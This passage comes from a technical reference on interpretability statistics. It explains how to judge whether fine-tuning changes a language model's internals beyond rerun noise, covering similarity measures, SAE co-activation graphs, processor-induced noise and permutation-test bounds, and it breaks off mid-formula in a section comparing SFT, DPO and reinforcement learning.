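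In their second test, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components (its independent directions of variation), weakest first, until the layer's distance from the intact version exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. This threshold was a rerun baseline, although they used it to judge deliberate damage and not the effect of training. CKA, the measure least affected by a new seed, was also the least sensitive to the damage. It passed the threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the last layer's components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold at about 85% of components, with accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

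They then checked whether internal distance predicts differences in behaviour. From each set of models, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They ranked the others twice, by internal distance from the reference and by difference in accuracy, and compared the two rankings using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

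| What varied among the BERT models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and choice of layer | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs built to defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

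The distances gave some indication of how differently models would behave on unusual inputs when the models shared a base, but almost none when the pretraining seed also varied. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on the last two tests (it ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on the word-overlap test), or that the measures may work poorly when variation comes from two stages of training at once. Whatever the reason, a small distance between two separately pretrained models is weak evidence that they behave alike.

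*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) widened the comparison to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare internal distance with differences in the models' predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently, for example on correct or random labels. The last checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers as closer than distant ones.

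No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half. CKA also did poorly on some language tests, despite ranking first. In one, BERT models were trained on data containing an artificial clue to the correct label, and the clue was more reliable for some models than for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 0.38 at separating the models by how reliable their clue had been. It scored 1.00 on the corresponding image and graph tests.

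How the data was prepared also mattered. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to the same size. The scaled version scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, while the unscaled version scored 0.86. All these results come from the last layer of classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.7 billion parameters.

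In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared their own graph-based measure with four others, including CKA, and gave each its own rerun band. Where training had changed the model a lot, every contrast fell outside the band on all five measures. For four runs with contrasts near the band's edge, the number outside it ranged from zero with CKA to three with another measure. So the choice of measure matters most when the change is small, and an analyst could then try several measures and report only the one that gives the result they want.

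### The co-activation graph

Chen and colleagues avoid the correspondence problem by comparing only models that share a base. They build their graph of co-active features for each checkpoint as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 fixed passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, each cut to 64 tokens. Record the activations at the last token in layers 14 and 22.
2. Encode each set of activations with an SAE trained on the base model. This gives 50 active features per layer.
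3. Multiply the strength of each active feature in layer 14 by the strength of each active feature in layer 22. There are at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 products. Keep the largest 2,000 for each passage.
4. Average each pair's product over the 500 passages, counting it as zero wherever it is missing. The average is the weight of the edge that joins the two features.
5. Keep the 10,000 heaviest edges, out of more than a billion possible pairs.

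The displacement between two checkpoints depends only on which edges they keep. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of edges, it is

*D* = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or 1 minus the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity.

A small version, with twelve candidate edges and room for ten, illustrates what the measure picks up:

| Edge | Weight before | Weight after | Kept before | Kept after |
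|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| b to h (seven edges) | 10 to 40 | Unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| i | 8.2 | 7.8 | Yes | No |
| j | 8.1 | 7.9 | Yes | No |
| k | 8.0 | 8.3 | No | Yes |
| l | 7.9 | 8.1 | No | Yes |

Eight edges are in both sets and twelve are in at least one, so *D* = 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Replacing a fifth of the edges gives a displacement of a third because each replacement counts as both a lost edge and a gained edge. In general, replacing *x* of *N* edges gives *D* = 2*x*/(*N* + *x*). In the real graph, a displacement of 0.06 means about 310 of the 10,000 edges changed, and 0.036 means about 180 did.

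All of the displacement in the example comes from four nearly tied edges whose weights moved by less than half a point. The large drop in edge a contributes nothing, because the edge stays in the top ten. Likewise, in the real graph, the heaviest edge of the base model fell from 3,597 to 3,388 after supervised fine-tuning, but this drop did not affect *D*. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the top 2,000 or 5,000 edges, and the fine-tuned model still stood out from the reruns.

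The measured distance also depends on the choice of passages. On prompts from the function-calling task used in training, distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much as on general text, enough to hide even the effect of fine-tuning. An edge records only that two features are active on the same passages, which doesn't establish that one influences the other.

### Why the dictionary stays fixed

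The comparison matches graph edges by name, so feature 12,000 must mean the same thing in every checkpoint. That would not hold if the analyst trained a new SAE for each checkpoint. Even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their features, and the comparison would count those differences as differences between checkpoints.

The size of the disagreement depends on the study. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. An SAE detects features with its encoder weights and writes them back with its decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose found the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B by counting a feature as shared only if both sets of weights matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

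In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoders. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity with any feature there was at least 0.7.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Weights that must match | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
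| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% on average |
| GPT-2 (earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite) | Fewer than in their own SAEs | Other rules | Over 90% |

The rows differ in several ways at once, so the table doesn't show the cause. Paulo and Belrose varied some settings separately and found that larger dictionaries and more active features per text reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The older type of SAE used in the earlier GPT-2 work was also more repeatable. Requiring one-to-one pairs made little difference in either study. SAE benchmark scores also vary with the seed, and by more than researchers had assumed, according to a 2026 study by Chanin that Chen and colleagues cite.

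A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect structure shared across training runs. In the GPT-2 experiment, most features came back in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. The individual directions of these unstable features differed between SAEs, but together they lay largely within the same subspace of the activations. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for much of the variation among another's, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked about as well on a different one.

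Each SAE seems to divide a shared region along axes that depend on its seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data where they knew the true features. They also found that unstable features mattered less individually. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction of the activations far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often.

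The subspace result suggests that an analyst could compare the regions two dictionaries cover. That comparison doesn't help with a graph whose edges join individual features, so Chen and colleagues use one dictionary, trained on the base model, for every checkpoint.

Training may move activations in directions that the base model's dictionary can't represent. The dictionary left about 5.9% of the variance unexplained in the base model and in both the fine-tuned and the reinforcement-learning model, so its average fit didn't worsen. But changes are small compared with the activations themselves, so the dictionary could represent them poorly without much effect on the overall figure. When Chen and colleagues compared the actual change in activations with the change as the dictionary represented it, the cosine similarity was only 0.32 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.26 for reinforcement learning.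 The dictionary therefore responds to a change but captures its direction only in part. A crosscoder, which is fitted to both models, would avoid relying on the base model's features, but it would be subject to the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found.

### A dictionary of random directions

The result might also depend on this particular dictionary. Chen and colleagues cite Korznikov and others (2026), who found that random directions did as well as trained dictionaries on several standard evaluations. They therefore replaced the trained SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions, kept about 50 active at a time as before, and rebuilt eight graphs.

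| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement between reruns | 0.037 | 0.120 |
| Standard deviation between reruns | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Displacement from base to fine-tuned model | 0.063 | 0.160 |
| Standard deviations between the two | 15.9 | 16.4 |

All distances grew in this control, but the fine-tuned model stood out just as clearly. Detecting the change therefore didn't require a trained dictionary, so the result isn't evidence that the SAE's features are the model's real units of computation. Identifying which features changed still requires the trained dictionary, and this control can't show whether the features are named correctly.

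Chen and colleagues drew only one set of random directions. A second draw might have given a different separation, so the control does not show that any random dictionary would work. The baseline was also borrowed from reinforcement-learning reruns, and the trained-dictionary graphs were produced on a mixture of processors.

### Noise from the processor

After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues found that they could not reproduce their stored graph of the base model on the processors they had used for later graphs. Although the model, dictionary, passages and code were the same, the stored and recomputed graphs were 0.0367 apart, about the same distance as between two reruns of the fine-tuning.

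The researchers rebuilt four stored graphs on the types of graphics processor that had originally produced them, Nvidia's L40S and A100, and all four matched the originals to the last bit. On the newer H200, the same graphs were 0.03 to 0.037 away from the originals. The difference therefore comes from the type of processor, and repeating the measurement on one type would never reveal it. They think each type rounds its 16-bit arithmetic differently, which reorders edges close to the 10,000-edge cutoff.

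The contrasts moved much less. They ranged from 0.0588 to 0.0630 when the base graph came from an L40S and the fine-tuned graphs from an H200, and from 0.0571 to 0.0615 when every graph came from an H200. This is probably because the same nearly tied edges change places under any small disturbance, so the effects of the processor and of training overlap instead of adding up. If so, any slight change in activations displaces this graph by roughly 0.03 to 0.04, which makes the graph a poor tool for ranking small changes by size.

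A shift of 0.002 did not matter for a contrast far outside its band, but near the edge it changed which runs counted as outside, and Chen and colleagues withdrew one conclusion as a result. They now build the graphs for a band and its contrasts on one type of processor and record the hardware and software versions with each graph. Two models assessed months apart, on whatever machines were free, would not meet this condition unless someone kept the earlier model's weights and measured them again.

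### When rounding sets the scale

A z-score is a common way to express the size of a contrast. It is the contrast's distance from the average rerun value, divided by the standard deviation between reruns. When that standard deviation is very small, rounding can determine the z-score.

This happened with a second statistic that Chen and colleagues computed from the same graphs. The weighted edge cosine compares edge weights as well as which edges are present, so a change like the one in edge a would affect it. They stored the values to four decimal places, and the 15 pairs of reruns gave only three different values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, with a standard deviation of 0.000046. The value for the base and fine-tuned models was 0.9976. A draft of the paper reported a z-score of −30.7, which is negative because the statistic measures similarity.

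Rounding to four decimal places can change a value by up to 0.00005, which is more than the standard deviation used as the divisor in the draft. The score therefore depended on how the true values happened to round, so the researchers withdrew it. They now score a statistic only if the standard deviation of its band exceeds the smallest step in which they report it, here 0.0001. The Jaccard similarity of the same 15 pairs meets this rule, with 14 different values and a standard deviation of 0.0016, which is 16 times the reporting step.

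Chen and colleagues recomputed the cosine at full precision, which changed the draft's number but not its conclusion. The smallest fine-tuning contrast was 2.2 times the largest distance between reruns.

Some statistics can't vary between checkpoints because the dictionary's settings fix them. Researchers often use the average number of active features to check whether training has made a model's activity sparser. The Qwen dictionary always selects exactly 50 features, so the average was 50.0 for every checkpoint and rerun. This result is not evidence that training left sparsity unchanged.

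### Properties the base model already had

Many studies compute a statistic on a trained model and attribute an unusual value to the training, without comparing two graphs. In the graph of the model trained by reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active layer-22 features, about 22 of them, received 42.9% of the incoming weight. To check whether this concentration could arise by chance, Chen and colleagues took the base model's graph and shuffled its weights among its existing edges. Across 3,000 shuffles, the top 1% received 33.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

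After reinforcement learning, the model's concentration was about 20 standard deviations above chance, but the base model, which had received no reinforcement learning, had almost the same concentration, at 42.7%. The shuffling test shows that the concentration isn't accidental, but it doesn't show whether it arose during reinforcement learning.

For statistics of this kind, Chen and colleagues use a matched-base control. They compute the statistic on the base model with the same dictionary and passages, and attribute only the difference to training. Here the difference is 0.2 percentage points. Three other reinforcement-learning runs from the same base changed the share by 0 to 0.2 points. The control complements the rerun band, since a difference from the base could still be within the variation between reruns.

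The base model of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, also had a high concentration, at 34.7%. The instruction-tuned version's concentration was 6.2 percentage points higher, so heavier training may change it. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the tuned model is normally given input in a chat format. The passages lacked that format, which could explain part of the difference.

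A comparison across model sizes produced another false effect. An early draft reported that concentration in the top 1% of features rose from 51.1% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 84.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The first figure came from a different model, and the two figures used different definitions of the top 1%. With the top 1% defined as 1% of all features in the dictionary, the share still rose from 71.1% to 84.0%, but the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so its top 1% contained 655 features instead of 328. When only active features were counted, the share fell from 42.7% to 35.2%.

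## Scoring a difference against the reruns, and what a given number of reruns can prove

After training *k* reruns and measuring every checkpoint in the same way, an analyst scores a difference in five steps. Chen and colleagues define these steps for similarities, but the steps also work for displacements.

1. Compute the *k* contrasts, writing *c*ₛ for the contrast of run *s*.
2. Compute the displacement between every two runs. There are *m* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 such pairs.
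3. Find the band's range, its mean *d̄* and its standard deviation, SD = √(Σ(*d* − *d̄*)²/(*m* − 1)), where the sum runs over the *m* pairs.
4. Count the contrasts outside the band.
5. Compute *z*ₛ = (*c*ₛ − *d̄*)/SD for each contrast.

The following displacements are invented, but similar in size to those of the small Qwen models:

| | Base | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.037 | | | |
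| Run 2 | 0.039 | 0.034 | | |
| Run 3 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.035 | |
| Run 4 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.038 |

The contrasts are in the "Base" column, and the other six numbers are the rerun distances. The band runs from 0.034 to 0.038, with a mean of 0.036 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. The four contrasts have *z*-scores of 0.7, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5, and the last three are outside the band.

Unlike the standard deviation, the range can widen but never narrow as runs are added, so a range from a few runs is usually too narrow. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of methods for training with low-precision arithmetic, takes its noise range from three repeated runs and warns that this may understate the true variability. If scores never tie, a fourth run of the same recipe has a 50% chance of scoring outside the range of the first three, because each of the four runs is equally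 likely to be the highest or the lowest.

### Why z is not a probability

In a normal distribution, a value at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 4,300 draws. That rate doesn't apply to the *z* of 3.5 in the example, because the six rerun distances are not independent. Each run appears in three of them, so if run 4 is unusual, all three of its distances grow together. In the table, those three average 0.037 and the other three average 0.035.

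A standard formula, given in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), shows how much this matters for the band's mean. Let *V* be the variance of a single distance, and *V*₁ the part of it that comes from one run being generally far from or close to the others. The variance of the mean over all pairs is

[2*V* + 4(*k* − 2)*V*₁] / [*k*(*k* − 1)]

If each distance is the sum of a contribution from each of its two runs, *V*₁ is half of *V*, and the expression reduces to 2*V*/*k*. The mean is then only as precise as a mean over *k*/2 independent distances, so six distances from four runs give the same precision as two independent ones, and 190 distances from 20 runs give the same precision as ten. If no run tends to be farther from the others than any other run is, *V*₁ is zero, and the mean is as precise as if all the distances were independent. A real band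 will fall between these two cases.

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, showed how unreliable an interval can be when it ignores the overlap between pairs. He used an artificial case with a known answer, in which each unit is 1 with probability one fifth and 0 otherwise, and the quantity of interest is how often two units match. With 40 units there are 780 pairs, and a nominal 95% interval that treated them as independent contained the true value only 31% of the time. With 160 units and 12,720 pairs, this fell to 16%, because the interval shrank much faster than the real uncertainty. When Huang replaced the overlapping pairs with the same number of unrelated ones, the same formula gave 95% coverage. Huang studied leaderboards of AI agents, but the arithmetic applies to any comparison of all pairs.

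The usual solution is to treat the run as the unit of evidence. *Mostly Reading* (2026) does this for 150 fine-tuned adapters, each trained on a different document. To test whether adapters for similar documents resemble each other, it shuffles the document labels among the 150 adapters, then relabels the 11,175 pairs to match.

Even if the rerun distances were independent, any probability calculated from *z* would depend on the shape of the distribution far beyond the observed distances. For supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues report a *z* with a magnitude of about 18. Under a normal distribution, this would correspond to a probability of less than one in 10⁷⁰, which four training runs cannot establish. They therefore use *z* only to describe how far a contrast is from the band.

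### The odd one out

Getting a valid probability from few runs requires a weaker assumption. One is that the checkpoints are *exchangeable*, meaning that relabelling them would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. The distances can then depend on each other in any way and don't have to be normally distributed. Statisticians test exchangeability by shuffling labels and recomputing a statistic, which is called a permutation test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents permutation tests in general as tests of exchangeability.

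Chen and colleagues use exchangeability to express the idea that the new training changed the model no more than repeating it would. Under this null hypothesis, the base model behaves like one more run. Their Proposition 1 then gives two bounds for *k* ≥ 2:

- The contrast for one run, chosen in advance, is outside the band with probability at most 1/*k*.
- All *k* contrasts are outside the band with probability at most 1/(*k* + 1).

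The second bound comes from asking which checkpoint is the odd one out, meaning that each of its distances to the others is larger than every distance between those others. When all *k* contrasts are outside the band, the base is the odd one out. If the labels are arbitrary, each of the *k* + 1 checkpoints is equally likely to be the odd one out.

At most one of the *k* + 1 checkpoints can be odd. Suppose two checkpoints, A and C, were both odd, and let G be any third checkpoint. Since A is odd, A is farther from G than C is. But since C is odd, C is also farther from G than A is, which is a contradiction. The *k* + 1 events, one for each checkpoint being odd, are therefore equally likely and can't overlap, so each has a probability of at most 1/(*k* + 1).

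The first bound is looser because an unusual run can be far from an ordinary base. There are *k*(*k* + 1) ways to choose one checkpoint as the base and another as the run to compare with it. Chen and colleagues prove that at most *k* + 1 of these choices can produce a contrast outside the band at the same time, so each choice has a probability of at most 1/*k* of doing so.

Their proof also supports two results that they don't state. The first is that the probability of at least one contrast being outside is at most 2/(*k* + 1), because at most two checkpoints could be the base and have any contrast outside. An analyst who looks at all the contrasts and reports the largest should use this figure. The second is that the bound of 1/(*k* + 1) already applies to the probability of two or more contrasts being outside. Suppose that A and C could each be the base and have two or more contrasts outside.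 Then A would have an outside contrast with some checkpoint other than C, and C would have one with some checkpoint other than A. Each of these two distances would have to be larger than the other, which is impossible.

| Reruns (*k*) | Rerun pairs | One run chosen in advance is outside | All runs, or at least two, are outside | At least one run is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
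| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 171 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

The last three columns give the largest probability each result can have under exchangeability. In the invented example, three of four contrasts are outside, so the bound is 0.20, almost a thousand times the normal tail probability of the largest *z*.

The table doesn't include the size of the effect. Once the base is the odd one out, moving it ten times further away doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking provides no more evidence. Chen and colleagues also construct exchangeable distributions that reach both of their bounds exactly, so the bounds can't be lowered without further assumptions. Reaching the conventional 0.05 threshold this way takes at least 19 reruns, and they later trained 20 for one recipe.

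This limit applies to permutation tests in general. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the exact p-value as (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of shuffles that give distinct results and *b* is how many of those exceed the observed one. The added 1 counts the observed arrangement as one of the possibilities. Five checkpoints can be relabelled in 120 ways, but reordering the four runs changes nothing, so only which checkpoint is labelled the base matters. That leaves five possibilities, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5.

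Chen and colleagues reject ranking a contrast among the rerun distances instead of among the runs, because exchangeable runs do not make a contrast exchangeable with the rerun distances. With four runs, a contrast larger than all six distances would rank first of seven, giving a p-value of 1/7, or 0.14. With 20 runs, the p-value would be 1/191. These values are lower than the bound of 1/*k*, which some exchangeable distributions reach.

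Rules other than counting contrasts outside the band are also valid. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) includes a general lemma that ranks of exchangeable items give valid p-values. An analyst could therefore score each checkpoint by its average distance from the others and rank the scores. In the example, the base has the highest average (0.0393, against 0.0360 to 0.0380 for the runs), so the p-value is again 1/5. This rule uses all the distances and doesn't depend on whether one of them falls just outside the band. But the bound holds only if the analyst chooses the rule before seeing the distances, because trying several rules and reporting the best result invalidates it. Testing thousands of single features creates the same problem and needs a separate correction.

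With only four reruns, the case for an effect also needs other evidence. Chen and colleagues rely on the size of the change and on a replication with a second model. Replication can also lower the bound. If two unrelated base models each have four reruns, and all contrasts fall outside the rerun range in both, the probability of this result under exchangeability is at most 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. This takes eight reruns instead of 19, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the training had an effect beyond rerun noise in at least one of the two models.

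### Comparing two recipes

The number of runs needed is much smaller for a different question: whether two recipes move the same base by different distances. The analyst trains *n*₁ runs of one recipe and *n*₂ of the other, and measures how far each run is from the base. If the two recipes are interchangeable, the labels "first recipe" and "second recipe" are arbitrary. Part (c) of Chen and colleagues' proposition then says that the two sets of displacements occupy separate ranges with probability at most

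2 · *n*₁! · *n*₂! / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)!

With four runs of each recipe, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs carry the first label. Only two of them separate the groups completely, one with all of the first recipe's scores above the second's and one with all of them below. If the labels were assigned at random, the probability of complete separation would therefore be 2/70, or 1/35.

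| Runs of each recipe | Largest probability of separate ranges |
|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1/10 |
| 4 + 4 | 1/35 |
| 5 + 5 | 1/126 |
| 2 + 6 | 1/14 |
| 1 + 7 | 1/4 |

The last two rows use the same eight runs as the second row but divide them unevenly, which weakens the result. Comparing one run against several is common, because a developer may have many runs of an old recipe and a single run of the new one. The single run would need to be compared with 39 others to reach 0.05.

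The exchangeability assumption is also more natural here. The base is a fixed reference point instead of being treated as an extra run, and two groups of independent runs are exchangeable if their recipes produce the same distribution of results. This is the ordinary two-sample problem, and *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) explains that permutation tests for it control the rate of false alarms even in small samples.

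But separate ranges don't show that either recipe moved the model further from the base than its own reruns are from each other. They also don't show that the recipe further from the base has the larger consistent effect, because noise also adds to that distance, so a recipe whose runs scatter more widely will tend to end up further away.

Two recipes could also move the base equally far in different directions. Comparing distances from the base would miss this, but comparing the runs with each other can detect it. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* describes a similar statistic for testing whether a brain region responds differently to different images. It is the average distance between responses to different images minus the average distance between responses to the same image. For training runs, the analyst would subtract the average distance within recipes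 from the average distance between recipes, then shuffle the recipe labels among whole runs and recompute the difference. With four runs of each recipe, there are 35 distinct ways to split the eight runs into two groups of four, so the lowest possible p-value is again 1/35.

### The base is the runs' common origin

The bounds for a single recipe assume that the base is one more draw from the same process as its fine-tuned versions, but it isn't, because every run started from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, calling exchangeability "a modelling choice", and they do not claim that their bounds are conservative for their graphs. Two calculations, which are this reference's own illustrations, show how the shared origin affects the comparison.

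Suppose that run *s* ends at

*M*ₛ = *M*₀ + *μ* + *ε*ₛ

where *M*₀ is the base, *μ* is the change that every run shares, and *ε*ₛ is noise that averages zero, is independent from run to run, and has total variance *σ*². This is the earlier picture of a common and a private shift, but the noise no longer has to be exactly perpendicular to anything.

The cross terms average zero, so the squared distance averages |*μ*|² + *σ*² from the base to a run and 2*σ*² between two runs. As before, the contrasts are larger only if the shared change is larger than the noise.

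For example, if *σ*² = 1 and |*μ*|² = 0.64, the averages are 1.64 and 2, and the contrasts will usually be inside the band. More reruns would not help, because they would only make the estimates of these two averages more precise.

If there is no shared change, the averages are 1 and 2. The base is then at the centre of its runs, closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it doesn't look like the odd one out. For distances that behave like this, false alarms should therefore be rarer than the bounds allow, and the main drawback of the common origin is missed changes. A contrast well outside the band is evidence that a shared change exists and is larger than the noise.

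The displacement between two graphs depends on which edges they keep, so it needs its own calculation. If each rerun independently keeps a given edge of the base graph with probability *p*, a rerun differs from the base at that edge with probability 1 − *p*. Two reruns differ there if only one of them keeps the edge, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first probability by the second gives 1/(2*p*).

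| Chance that a rerun keeps the edge | Base and rerun differ | Two reruns differ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5 |

An edge contributes more to the contrast than to the rerun distance only if more than half of the reruns change it, either by losing an edge that the base has or by adding one that it lacks. The average contrast for a whole graph can therefore exceed the average rerun distance only if there are some edges that most reruns change.

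Edges with a ratio of 1 are probably common near the cutoff. As the processor tests showed, almost any disturbance reshuffles the nearly tied edges there, so whether such an edge makes the top 10,000 is close to a coin toss. For these edges the base looks like one more run, and exchangeability is a reasonable description. A contrast that is level with the rerun distances could therefore come entirely from these edges, with no shared change. It could equally come from a mixture of edges that every run changes, which push the ratio up, and edges that runs rarely change, which pull it down towards a half. The displacements alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

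### Estimating the shared change directly

The comparison with the band misses small shared changes because the contrast contains noise. An analyst can remove that noise, on average, by comparing different runs' changes from the base. The *inner product* of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two different runs,

(*M*ₛ − *M*₀)·(*M*ₜ − *M*₀) = (*μ* + *ε*ₛ)·(*μ* + *ε*ₜ)

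Every term containing noise averages to zero, because the noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other. This leaves |*μ*|², so the average inner product over all pairs of runs estimates the squared size of the shared change.

For straight-line distances, this requires no new measurements, because the average inner product equals the average squared contrast minus half the average squared rerun distance. In the example, this gives 1.64 − 2/2 = 0.64, which recovers a shared change that the band would have hidden.

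Neuroscientists have used the same idea for years to compare patterns of brain activity. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that noise in the measured patterns makes the distances between them too large. Neuroscientists correct this by estimating the difference between two patterns twice, from independent measurements, and taking the inner product of the two estimates. When two patterns are truly identical, an ordinary distance still comes out positive, but the corrected distance is distributed symmetrically around zero, according to *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*. Negative estimates are therefore normal, and replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* applies the method across scanning sessions to test whether the brain's representation of the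 fingers remains stable over time.

Brain researchers, however, measure both patterns again in each session, whereas all the fine-tuned runs share one base measurement. Any error in that measurement enters both changes and does not average out. If the analyst measured the base on one type of processor and the runs on another, the shift between processors would look like a change that every run shares. So the rule of using one type of processor for all checkpoints matters as much here as it does for the band.

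For graphs, the inner product is the number of edges that two runs both change. In the first fine-tuning example, the displacement from the base was about 0.06, or roughly 620 edges lost or gained. Two runs were about 0.036 apart, or 370 edges. They therefore share about (620 + 620 − 370)/2 = 435 changes, or 70% of each run's total.

Some of that overlap may still be due to chance. If an edge is so close to the cutoff that each run is as likely as not to change it, two runs will both change it a quarter of the time, but four runs will all change it only once in 16 times. With more runs, the analyst can therefore distinguish such edges from those that the training reliably removes, which would be missing from every run.

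The estimate's precision depends on how the noise is spread. If it is spread evenly over *D* independent directions, the inner product of two runs' noise has a standard deviation of *σ*²/√*D*, which is small when *D* is in the thousands. A handful of runs gives a poor estimate if most of the noise is in a few directions. The pairs also share runs, as they do in the band, so the analyst should judge the uncertainty by leaving out one run at a time, not one pair.

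The average inner product can also be used to test whether the runs share any change. If they share none, and each run's noise is as likely to point one way as the exact opposite, the analyst can reverse the signs of some runs' changes and recompute the average. With *k* runs this gives 2^(*k*−1) distinct arrangements, so six runs could reach a p-value of 1/32, far fewer than the 19 needed with the band. But training noise may not be symmetric in this way. The hypothesis of no shared change is also easier to reject, since training on the same data will almost always leave some common trace. The estimated size of the shared change, relative to the noise, is usually more informative than the p-value. Even if that estimate is small, showing that the change is negligible would take an equivalence test.

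### Where inner products can mislead

All of this assumes that the same change looks the same in every run. Activations on the same texts roughly meet this assumption when all the runs start from one base, but the weights of LoRA adapters often do not. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with two seeds and otherwise identical settings. The cosine similarity between the two weight changes was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. They attribute the low similarity to the adapters' random starting weights, which determine what each adapter reads from the model. The adapters' main output directions agreed at 0.99, and the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint between the two sets of weights, so the researchers regard the two runs as the same solution.

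An analyst who compared those weights by inner product would conclude that the runs share little. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar gap for image models fine-tuned with different seeds. Across 18 pairs of runs, the weight changes had cosine similarities of 0.14 to 0.24, while the changes in how images matched text prompts had similarities of 0.93 to 0.97.

The rerun band has the same weakness when checkpoints are compared by their weights. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) compares adapters for a model that detects flaws in microscope images. Adapters trained on different data with the same seed were a relative distance of 0.21 to 0.39 apart, while adapters trained on the same data with different seeds were 1.08 to 1.10 apart. By that measure, changing the data matters far less than changing the seed. The paper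 concludes that such distances are not a valid noise floor and compares the models' outputs on shared inputs instead.

Weights can still show a shared change if the measure depends less on exact coordinates. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* takes the 16 strongest output directions of each run's weight change and measures how much the spaces they span overlap between two runs, where 1 means complete overlap. For supervised fine-tuning with two seeds, the overlap was 0.32 in one small model and 0.51 in another, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for random directions. In the second model, runs on different data overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.13, so much of the overlap between seeds was specific to the training data.

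## A worked comparison: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on one base model

Chen and colleagues applied the whole procedure to three common kinds of further training on Qwen3-1.7B. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was clearly outside its rerun band. The effect of preference training was at the edge of its band, where small details of the measurement changed the result. The effect of reinforcement learning was not detectable, although the model had learned its task.

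### The three recipes

Every run trained the same base model in function calling, which means responding to a request by writing a correctly formatted call to a piece of software. The examples came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trained the model to reproduce correct calls.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the preference training, used pairs of calls, one correct (*y*⁺) and one wrong (*y*⁻). For each pair, it minimises

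−log σ(*β* · [log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))])

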